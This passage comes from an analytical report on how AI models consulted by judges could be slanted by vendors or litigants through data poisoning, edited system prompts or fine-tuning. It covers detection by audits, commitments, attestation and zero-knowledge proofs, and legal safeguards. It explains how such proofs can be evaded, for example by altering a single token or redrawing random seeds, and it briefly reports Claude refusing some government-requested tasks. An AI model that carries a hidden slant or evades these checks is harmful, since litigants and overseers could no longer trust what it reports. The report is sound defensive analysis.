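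An auditor looking for this kind of tilt needs an outside standard, and surveys can provide one for ordinary meaning. GPT-4 matched the majority of American respondents in 83% of 138 insurance disputes, which leaves about 23 mismatches. If 17 of those 23 had favoured the insurer, the same sign test would give a p-value of about 0.03. That would be a reason to investigate, though a model can be too strict about coverage without anyone having planned it. A survey of the public wouldn't help much with a doctrine on which courts disagree.

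The test would also miss a bias that depends on something other than the parties' names, such as the name of a law firm or a set of facts that identifies one case. A capable model might identify 400 short, tidy disputes as a test and treat the parties more evenly than it would in real cases.

### Does comparing several models help?

Judge Newsom's suggestion of asking several models works best against tampering by a single company, because other companies' models would probably not share the slant. If the models disagreed, the judge would have a reason to look more closely, but disagreement by itself is weak evidence of tampering, because models that nobody has tampered with also disagree about hard questions.

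Comparing models is more informative when combined with the name-swap test. An expert could run the same 400 pairs on models from five companies. If all five favour A, the cause is more likely to be training data they share than one company's tampering. If only A's own model does, tampering becomes more plausible, though a model can favour its maker without anyone intending it.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of giving a slanted reading. If the errors are independent, all three readings will be slanted 0.1% of the time. If half of each model's risk comes from the same planted web pages, all three will be slanted about 5% of the time, 50 times as often.

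Developers increasingly train models on other models' output, so models can also pick up errors from each other. Prasanna and colleagues found that hidden behaviours passed to a second model through answers to everyday questions, even after they removed every answer that their automated check flagged as showing the behaviour. A company that checked such data for bias could find nothing wrong. This hidden transfer seems to be much weaker between models with different pretraining, which offers some protection when the models come from different companies. But an openly slanted explanation of a clause could still pass to any model trained on it.

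The same problem affects audits that use other developers' models as a baseline. Kane and colleagues compared Google's Gemma with models from two other developers and showed that Gemma has an unusual tendency to express distress. Their comparison worked because the other developers' models lacked that tendency. If all the models had learned the same slanted reading of an insurance exclusion, the comparison would not have revealed it. An older open-weight model could be a better baseline for a recent dispute, provided its developer finished training it before anyone had a reason to plant the text.

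## Could a company prove that it had not altered its model?

A company accused of slanting its model would want to show that it still uses the same weights and prompts, that they produced the disputed answer, and that it made both honestly. Cryptography and secure hardware can support the first two claims, though mostly on small models so far. They can't show that the training was honest. These methods also need the company's cooperation, unlike statistical tests run by outsiders.

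### Fixing a version with a commitment

A commitment is a published cryptographic fingerprint that binds a company to particular weights without revealing them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design called a Merkle tree. The company splits the weights into blocks, computes a short fingerprint of each block, then fingerprints groups of fingerprints until one is left. Changing a single weight changes the final fingerprint, and finding different weights that produce the same final fingerprint is impractical. With a million blocks grouped in pairs, the company could later prove that one block belongs to the set by revealing that block and 20 fingerprints.

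The company would need to publish a fingerprint of the system prompt as well as the weights, because a fingerprint of the weights alone would not have exposed the edits to Grok's instructions. A system prompt is short enough for outsiders to guess and check against the fingerprint, so the company would add a secret random number to the prompt before fingerprinting it.

A commitment alone doesn't show that the company uses the committed version, because it could publish the fingerprint of one model and answer questions with another. Baser and colleagues also commit to the intermediate results behind each answer, which added less than 1% to the running time of a Llama 2 model. But their scheme assumes that a trusted party has published the model, so it doesn't suit a company that keeps its weights secret.

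### Secure hardware

Some AI chips can run a model in a sealed-off area that the machine's operator can't inspect or change. In a process called attestation, the chip fingerprints the software and weights loaded there and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer installed. An expert could compare this fingerprint with the company's published commitment. If the sealed area also signs each answer, the signature ties the answer to those weights. A prompt that comes from outside the sealed area needs its own record.

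Attestation doesn't slow a model too much for everyday use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which attestation reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

Its weakness is that the court has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to physical snooping. The method also works only on particular chips, and Song notes that these don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. LexisNexis lists Amazon's cloud among its hosts, so some answers that lawyers and judges receive may come from chips that can't support the method.

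### Running the question again

An expert with the weights could give the model the same question and check whether it gives the same answer. But even an unaltered model can give a different answer, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change between runs. In one test, a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off and still produced 80 different outputs.

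Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tell rounding from a real difference. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the company and the expert start from the same random seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When they differ, the expert calculates a gap:

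gap = (s<sub>v</sub> + T × g<sub>v</sub>) − (s<sub>c</sub> + T × g<sub>c</sub>)

Here s is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The subscript v marks the token the expert's copy chose, and c marks the one the company returned. Suppose "covered" scores 2.0 with noise of 0.1, and "excluded" scores 1.5 with noise of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the expert's copy chooses "excluded". If the company returned "covered", the gap would be 0.3. Rounding can reverse a near-tie, so an occasional tiny gap is normal, but large or frequent gaps suggest that something else produced the answer.

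In tests on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues needed only 300 tokens to detect heavily compressed weights almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They did not test a model fine-tuned to slant its answers. If such tampering turned a yes into a no, re-running that answer should reveal it quickly, because the two versions would diverge at that word.

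Outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as Claude, because it requires the weights. A court could perhaps appoint an expert to work inside the company under a confidentiality order. The expert would first check the weights against a commitment published before the dispute, then re-run the question with the saved prompt, documents and seed. A company that had kept only the answer could not support its claim this way.

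Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster check that compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It detected compressed weights after examining two tokens. But a dishonest company could write any text, run the real model over it and record the activity. The text would pass the check even though the model had not generated it.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

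A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its contents. The company publishes a commitment to its weights and sends a proof with the answer. Anyone can then check, without seeing the weights, that the committed weights produce that answer to that question.

Producing such proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, and an earlier one, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds per token for Llama 2 13B. At zkLLM's rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

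Most earlier systems also generated proofs for a simplified copy of the model that used whole-number arithmetic. In one system, the copy chose the same next token as the ordinary model only about 85% of the time. A valid proof for the copy might therefore not match the answer the company had given, and an honest company could be unable to prove that its answer was genuine.

Song's FlashProve-Next, released in November 2026, proves randomly chosen parts of the real computation instead:

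1. The company publishes one commitment covering its weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens.
2. It answers questions normally while software records intermediate results.
3. After each answer, it commits to that record. A calculation based on the record and the answer then determines which parts to check, so the company can't choose them.
4. It proves that those parts match the committed model, allowing for rounding.

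In the standard setting, the company has to prove 105 random samples from each of three groups of calculations. If half the calculations in a group were wrong, the probability that all 105 samples would miss the errors is 2<sup>−105</sup>. A dishonest company could start again with fresh random numbers, but even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be at most 2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>, about one in two trillion.

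The table compares the costs. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times give only a rough idea of the progress.

| System | Model | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | Llama 2 7B | One token | 44 minutes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | One token | 13 minutes, after 16 minutes to create the commitment |
| FlashProve-Next, first version | Qwen3-0.6B | 315 samples from one response | 65 minutes |
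| FlashProve-Next, newer version | Qwen3-0.6B | 153 samples from one response | 9.5 minutes |
| FlashProve-Next, newer version | Qwen3-4B | 6 samples from one response | 4.6 minutes |

The response in the 65-minute run was short. The whole exchange, including the hidden prompt and reasoning, was 152 tokens, and the model wrote it in about four seconds. The newer version still takes about 100 times as long as the model takes to answer, and it needs someone outside the company to supply a random number after the answer is fixed. An ordinary processor can check the finished proof in about 11 seconds.

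The largest model for which Song proved a full response is Qwen3-4B. Six samples are far too few for a strong guarantee. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Song proved only one component, with the weights revealed, and did not link the result to the answer the user received. FlashProve, a related 2026 system, handled a 400-billion-parameter model, but it too proved a whole-number version of the model.

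Speed matters less to a court than to a company with millions of users, because a court might need proof of only one disputed answer. But the company would have to record the intermediate results when it gave the answer. In tests on Qwen3-4B, recording them reduced throughput by 1% to 13%.

### What the proof covers, and what it misses

FlashProve-Next works best against an edited system prompt. The committed prompt is part of every proof, so an employee who secretly changed one line could no longer produce valid proofs without publishing a new commitment. Users would see that something had changed, but they couldn't read the prompt or tell whether the change was to the prompt or the weights. If every customer checked proofs against the same published commitment, the company also couldn't secretly give one court a different prompt.

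The proof is much weaker against small changes to an answer's wording, and changing one word can be enough to alter the meaning of a legal answer. Song designed the proof to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. Its standard setting lets a company replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. The strictest setting for which Song gives a cost lowers that limit to a tenth, but it costs 6.6 times as much.

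Suppose a company changes one token in a 300-token answer. The 105 samples of generated tokens would include it with probability:

1 − (299/300)<sup>105</sup> ≈ 0.30

The company would escape detection about 70% of the time, and if a proof failed, it could build another with fresh random numbers. If the changed token was an opening "No", the model would probably go on to justify that answer, and every later token could follow the committed rule exactly.

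A company could also slant an answer without changing any words. ChatGPT said no to the trampoline question 18 times out of 100, so a company that wanted a no could keep redrawing its random numbers until it got one, which would take between five and six attempts on average. Even a proof that checked every token wouldn't reveal this. Song lists this redrawing among the things the system doesn't protect against. Karvonen and colleagues' method is safer here if the user chooses the seed, because the company then can't redraw the random numbers.

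The proof might also miss light fine-tuning that gives the model a slight legal slant. Song's main tests of cheating used much cruder changes, such as compressing the weights, skipping layers and swapping in another model. Because the proof has to tolerate rounding, a change to the weights that stayed within that tolerance at every step could in principle pass. Nobody has tested whether a change that small could shift a legal answer.

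The system also doesn't show that retrieved documents are true or cover a filter that runs as a separate model. Part of its mathematics has been checked by computer, but the link between the formal proofs and the working program has not.

### A proven model can still be slanted

The table shows what each method can support when it works as designed, including the training records discussed below.

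| Method | Same weights and prompts as before | The answer came from them | They were honestly made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | No, but it fixes a version for later comparison | No | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, for whatever the chip fingerprints | Yes, if the sealed area signs the answer | No |
| Re-running with committed weights | Yes, for the answers re-run | Yes, apart from near-ties | No |
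| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, within its tolerances | Mostly, but small changes may pass | No |
| Training records | No | No | In part |

If a company trains its model to read arbitration clauses in its own favour and then commits to the weights, every later proof will be valid, but it would show only that the company had faithfully delivered the slanted model. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) also found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof about committed weights does not necessarily show that those weights are the meaningful model the provider claims.

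A commitment can still help a court because it has a date. If a company committed to its weights in January and nobody foresaw a lawsuit that began in June, the company can't have trained the model to favour a party in that lawsuit. This doesn't rule out a slant on subjects where the company has a lasting interest, such as copyright.

A commitment also makes audits more useful. An expert who runs the name-swap test on a committed version can apply the result to any answer proved to have come from that version. Without that proof, the company could say it had replaced the model since the audit, or a party could say the company had shown the auditor a different model.

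### What would training records add?

To support a claim of honest training, a company would need to record how it made the weights. For post-training, the records should include the example answers, the instructions given to the people who wrote them, the written principles, the rules for scoring answers and the names of those who approved the release. The company should commit to each record when it creates it, because an insider could rewrite a log later.

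An auditor could then test whether the records are true. The company would save the weights at intervals, and the auditor would start from one saved copy, repeat the training on the recorded data and compare the result with the next copy. Rounding errors build up over many steps, so the auditor would have to accept an approximate match. The proof systems described above all start from the finished weights, so none of them checks the training records.

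Spot checks would probably miss a small slant. If the company saved 1,000 intervals and tampered with one, an auditor who repeated 20 at random would have a 2% chance of picking it. Fine-tuning on a single false claim is quick, so the tampering could fit into a very short interval. The auditor would do better to repeat the whole last stage of training, where a company could most easily add a change, though this could be expensive for a leading model.

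Accurate records wouldn't settle the question either, because someone still has to judge the data. If employers' lawyers wrote the examples, the records could be complete and every example defensible, though a reviewer who knew employment law might notice that the examples as a whole favored employers. Records of pretraining data would also include any pages that a litigant had planted, since the company would have collected them in good faith, but an investigator could at least search the records for those pages.

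### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies are unlikely to publish their training data, so a court might have to rely on outsiders who have seen it. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to let outside assessors work inside the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

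Other assessors at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such assessors should see or how they should report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get access to source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't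 ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These terms are better than earlier ones. In June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which disclosed this requirement (METR, 2026). In early October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

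Critics say OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The messages could matter more than the model to a court worried about tampering, because they might show who asked for a change and why.

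The published subjects of these assessments don't include legal bias. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. A model slanted by its owner would be doing what its developer wants, to someone else's disadvantage, so Apollo could correctly find no sign of subversion in it. Faculty's work at Anthropic includes checking whether models behave as intended, and a deliberately slanted model would pass that test too.

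An assessor might still come across tampering by accident. METR has the right to publish findings on incidents and practices at Anthropic, which could include a case where an employee bypassed a review and changed Claude's instructions. But METR isn't looking for slanted readings of contracts, and without access to customer data it probably can't see what courts ask or what answers they get. The companies could ask assessors to check for legal bias as well, with lawyers on the team to judge the training examples.

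### What do vendors offer courts?

Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis appears to offer courts attestation, proofs of individual answers or a model version guaranteed to stay the same. The federal judiciary's contract for CoCounsel isn't public, so it could include a promise about versions. A vendor can request a dated version through a laboratory's API, but Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 suggest that a version name is weaker evidence than a commitment.

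Even if Anthropic began proving Claude's answers, a judge using CoCounsel would get only part of the benefit. The proof would cover the request Anthropic received, which includes Thomson Reuters' instructions and the documents its software selected. The court would need that whole request to check the proof, so Thomson Reuters would have to show it to the court, or at least commit to its own prompts and keep a record of what it sent. A court that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could fix the weights and prompts itself.

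## What do the rules require, and what can courts do to limit the risk?

Judges in the US federal courts and in England and Wales are expected to check a model's output and to protect confidential material. Neither the English guidance nor the published summary of the American guidance covers a vendor changing its model. The European Union has stricter rules for AI systems that assist judges, but their security provisions are aimed at outsiders, and the vendor assesses its own compliance. A party who suspects tampering might not even be able to find out whether the judge used a model. Courts can reduce the risk by keeping records and putting terms about model changes into their contracts.

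### Guidance for judges

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on July 31, 2025. It never published the text, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that October. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate decisions to AI, should be extremely cautious about using it on novel legal questions, should independently verify everything it produces, and should consider whether to disclose that they used it. The letter covers procurement and data security in general terms, but not changes to a model after a court has bought it.

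Independent verification depends on the judge staying alert. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) cites an experiment in which an autopilot failed during a flight. Almost all the students turned it off, but nearly half of the trained pilots left it on, although it was flying significantly worse than they could have by hand. If judges behave similarly, those who use a model often may be less likely to check its answers.

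Individual chambers set their own rules. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 24.1% of federal judges had no official AI policy, 20.4% formally prohibited AI use in chambers, and 17.6% discouraged it without banning it. Court administrators had offered no AI training to 45.5% of the judges.

The judiciary is working on more guidance for AI but may not adopt binding rules. Its AI task force has prepared 30 recommendations and may present further work within a year, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). However, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were close to shelving their attempt to write court rules for AI. One proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would apply to machine-generated opinions that a party offers at trial without an expert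 witness, but not to a judge's own research.

English judges have more detailed advice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that a model's data may contain deliberate misinformation and that a document may hide text from human readers. A litigant could use either method. The guidance does not discuss how a model's owner could tamper with it. It suggests that "alignment strategies" may reduce the biases a model picks up from its data, but alignment is part of post-training, the stage at which a company could most easily add a bias of its own.

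The guidance gives better protection by limiting what judges ask AI. It recommends against using AI for legal research that a judge can't verify independently, and treats AI as more useful for finding material the judge would recognise as correct. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT this way for part of a judgment in 2023. He already knew the answer, so a slanted model would have had little chance of misleading him. American federal judges, by contrast, use AI mostly for research.

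England and Wales also has a central body that could look for tampering. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) promises strict safeguards and robust testing. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes a passage that says all oversight of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools must go through one steering group. This group could demand notice of model changes on behalf of every court. In the United States, each of the 94 federal districts would have to demand notice separately, unless the judiciary's central contracts required it.

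### The EU AI Act and UNESCO's guidelines

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Purely administrative tools are excluded. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and human oversight, and must protect the system against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its outputs, including by data poisoning, which the Act names.

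This covers a litigant who plants text or a hacker who breaks in, but not the provider, which isn't an unauthorised third party to its own model. For this category, the provider also does the required assessment without an outside body, and repeats it after a substantial modification, so an owner who had slanted a model would be certifying it too. Regulators can demand documentation and training data, which gives them much more information than a litigant has.

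The Act's rules were originally due to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a court buying a product should check which date applies to the vendor. Whether a product falls into this category depends on what its provider intends it for, which makes general-purpose chatbots harder to classify. A court that officially adopted an ordinary chatbot for legal research might take on the provider's duties.

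UNESCO's guidelines for courts are recommendations, so they can influence what a court asks for in a contract but can't oblige a vendor to reveal a change. UNESCO (2024) released a draft for public comment after surveying people who work in justice systems about their use of AI.

### What could a party find out?

A losing party who suspects that the judge relied on a slanted model may never learn whether the judge used a model at all. English judges generally do not have to describe their research, and American federal judges only have to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Judges Newsom and Deahl chose to write about their use of chatbots.

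A few judges disclose more than they have to. Sarah Smith, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, issued a standing order that explains how she uses AI. National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift in Judicial Transparency* calls this an unusual step. She mainly uses CoCounsel, to do research, organise complex cases and test her rulings against case law. The order describes her general practice, so lawyers in her court know which product to test but not what she asked it in a particular case.

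Getting the prompt and the model version would be harder. American courts generally protect a judge's notes and private deliberations from discovery, and a clerk may not have saved the conversation. To protect confidentiality, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to turn off chat history in public chatbots, partly because the company then deletes conversations after 30 days. The best evidence of what the model wrote may therefore be gone by the time a party appeals. The EU requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but many appeals take longer.

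A company could refuse to explain its model because the details are trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept secret how it weighed each factor. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing the weights. The court replied that he could check the information about him that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required that such scores carry a written warning about the secrecy in future.

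Loomis at least knew that the judge had a score, and he could see his own answers to the program's questions. The employee in the example may not know what the court asked the model or what the model answered. A court that followed *Loomis* could also say that the model was only one of several aids, which is how Newsom proposed to use such models.

Even when material is a trade secret, a judge can let an expert examine it under a confidentiality order. A party requesting this would first need some evidence to justify the order. If the party knows which product was used, it can look for evidence by testing whether swapping the parties' names changes the model's answer. This costs a few dollars in API fees and doesn't require anyone's permission.

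Time limits could still defeat the claim. In federal civil cases, a party has at most a year to ask to reopen a judgment because of new evidence or an opponent's fraud. Fraud on the court itself has no fixed deadline, but judges define it narrowly. Hidden text in a filing might qualify, but a company's slanted model would be less likely to if the company had no part in the case.

### Is asking a model an improper contact?

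An ex parte communication is a contact between a judge and one side of a pending case without the other side present. The code of conduct for federal judges prohibits such contacts, with a few exceptions. Scher, then a law student, argues that consulting a general chatbot may break this rule.

The code doesn't define the term. The traditional reading covers contact made by or for one party. Scher relies on a broader reading that also covers outsiders such as law professors, which a comment in the American Bar Association's model code supports. Scher argues that a chatbot resembles an outsider more than a reference work because it gives each user a different answer and replies in conversation.

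Scher thinks the exceptions probably wouldn't help. A judge may get written advice from a disinterested expert on the law if the parties can object and respond. But Florida's Supreme Court refused to treat computer consultants as legal experts, and general chatbots aren't trained on the case law in Westlaw or Lexis. A judge's good intentions are no defence either. West Virginia's highest court rejected that excuse from a judge who had phoned a medical centre to speed up a case about an injured child's insurance payment.

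The argument is weak if nobody has tampered with the model. Search engines also give different users different results, and a research tool doesn't become an outsider with views about the case just because it has a conversational interface. The point about case law doesn't apply to CoCounsel, which draws on Westlaw.

The argument is much stronger if someone has tampered with the model. If an insurer bribes an employee to change a system prompt, and the changed answer reaches the judge, one side has secretly communicated with the judge about the case, which fits even the traditional reading. The judge wouldn't be at fault for a message that nobody could see, but the other party would still have been denied the chance to respond.

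A similar problem arises without tampering when the model's owner is a party to the case. A judge who asks ChatGPT about a contract in a lawsuit against OpenAI is consulting a system that one side trained and instructs. Courts could adopt a simple rule against this, but a judge using a legal product may not know whose model it uses.

The model code also bars judges from investigating the facts of a case on their own, and this rule may fit the typical case better. Waldon and colleagues note that most textualist judges and scholars treat ordinary meaning as partly a question of fact. If so, privately asking a chatbot what people mean by "landscaping" looks like factual research. But judges have long looked up words in dictionaries, and few people object.

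Whichever rule applies, the procedure for legal experts is a good solution. A judge who thinks a model's answer might matter can send both sides the question and the answer and let them respond before the ruling. The losing side would then have had a reason and a chance to test the model.

### California's training-data law

A party might also look for signs of a slant in what companies publish about how they trained their models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. A brief defending the law, by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers don't have to release the datasets or source code.

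xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It also says that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague about how much detail it requires.

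In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge continues. He wrote that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction requires more than that (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the order did not find the law constitutional. xAI appealed (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026), and the appeal was still pending in July, when the Knight Institute argued for more transparency in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

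Even if the law survives, it would reveal little about tampering. The 20 million tokens of invented documents that were enough to plant a false fact would be about 0.00013% of a 15-trillion-token training set, and a developer would have no reason to mention them in a high-level summary. A summary of training data also wouldn't cover changes to a system prompt.

The summary could help more with text planted on the web, because the law also requires developers to state when they collected their data. If a company stopped collecting before suspicious web pages appeared, those pages can't have influenced the model's training.

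### What the Anthropic ruling decided

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that a company's influence over its own model can count as a security risk. The judges voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. The D.C. Circuit is separate from the D.C. Court of Appeals, which decided the *Ross* case about the dog.

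Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for autonomous lethal weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under a 2018 procurement law. That law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

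Anthropic argued that words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to people with bad motives. The majority disagreed, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating the product. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

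The evidence included Claude's refusal of some tasks that government users requested. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

For courts worried about tampering, the ruling supports one useful idea, which is that a customer can treat a supplier's control over a model as a risk without proving misuse. But its reach is limited in several ways:

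- It did not find that Anthropic had secretly altered anything. The restrictions were openly stated, so they are not tampering in the sense used here.
- The law gives its powers to the heads of executive agencies, and the federal courts aren't executive agencies. The ruling neither stops a court from using Claude nor gives a litigant grounds to challenge a judge who does.
- The reasoning doesn't separate safer suppliers from riskier ones. Every AI company trains its models to do some things and refuse others, so on this reading any of them could be a risk.
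- A narrower law led to the opposite result. In August a federal court in California set aside a parallel designation under a statute that requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

The ruling may not last either, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

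The government in this dispute was trying to make a company change the terms on which it supplied a model. The majority had no reason to discuss vendors that give in to such pressure, but a court that hears cases against the government should worry about them as well as about vendors that resist.

### Comparing a court's options

Waldon and colleagues offer a five-part checklist for anyone who uses language models to interpret law:

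1. Use open models and interfaces.
2. Document the interaction settings.
3. Use multiple models and prompts.
4. Independently verify specific claims in the output.
5. Recruit domain experts.

The list mainly addresses misuse by judges and lawyers, but most of it also helps with tampering by vendors. An open model prevents silent changes, and documented settings let someone repeat the question later. Checking specific claims helps least, because a slanted reading may contain no false claims.

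The table compares the main options. The costs are rough 2026 estimates, explained below.

| Option | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with notice of changes | Routine updates that could hide tampering | A slant already in the model, or a vendor that breaks its promise | A contract term, and an older model |
| Stored prompts and outputs | What the judge asked and read | Prevents nothing by itself | About $30,000 a year for the whole federal judiciary, plus security |
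| Scheduled tests | Changes on the topics tested | Changes on other topics, and any earlier slant | Under $2,000 a year in API fees for 50 clauses, plus staff |
| Several models | A slant from one company | A slant in data the models share | Extra subscriptions and time |
| Open-weight model on the court's machines | Later changes by the developer, vendor or cloud host | Bias from training, and tampering by court staff | About $175,000 a year per server, plus staff |
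| Publicly built model | Control by a private owner | Planted web text and government influence | About $11 million in computing for one training run, plus staff and data |
| No models as evidence of meaning | Slanted definitions in rulings | Slanted research and summaries | No money, but the loss of one aid |

Storing a record of each question and answer is probably the best first step, because the other checks depend on it. Suppose 25,000 federal judges and staff each ask 20 questions a day for 250 days a year, and each record takes up a megabyte, including the retrieved documents. That adds up to 125 terabytes a year, which would cost $30,000 to keep for a year at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The risk of a leak is a bigger concern than the expense, since the records would reveal how judges were thinking about undecided cases. Courts would need to encrypt the records, restrict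 access to them and decide when a party may see the relevant entry.

A fixed version makes those records more useful, because an expert can ask the same model the same question months later. beSpacific's warning to courts about GPT-4o's retirement also recommends that a court know which model it uses and when that model changes, test it regularly on real court questions, and be able to switch it off quickly. Vendors may agree to such terms for a customer as large as the federal judiciary. A county court has much less bargaining power and might do better to join a statewide contract.

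The promise may also be hard to enforce. Facchini found that companies sometimes withdraw models with less notice than they had promised. Scheduled tests give a court some way to check whether the vendor is keeping its promise. Testing the model on 50 disputed clauses every month, with about 720 answers per clause to limit false alarms, would cost roughly $1,600 a year at the API prices used earlier. The court should keep the questions secret and send them through ordinary accounts, so that the vendor can't treat them differently.

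Using several models is worthwhile for an important question, provided that the court knows which company's model each product uses.

### A model on the court's own machines

An open-weight model on the court's own machines gives the strongest protection against later changes. The developer can't alter the copy, the court can read and save the system prompt, and nobody outside sees the questions. Renting a server with eight high-end AI chips at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $175,000 a year. If the federal judiciary needed 20 servers, the total would be about $3.5 million a year, or $140 for each of 25,000 users. Engineers and security staff could easily cost another $3.5 million.

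A court that runs its own model would still inherit any bias the developer trained into the weights. It would also give its own technical staff, or a contractor, the power to edit the system prompt. In some countries, the people who run the courts' computers work for a government department that is often a party in court. The court should have someone outside the technical team approve prompt changes and keep a copy of the logs.

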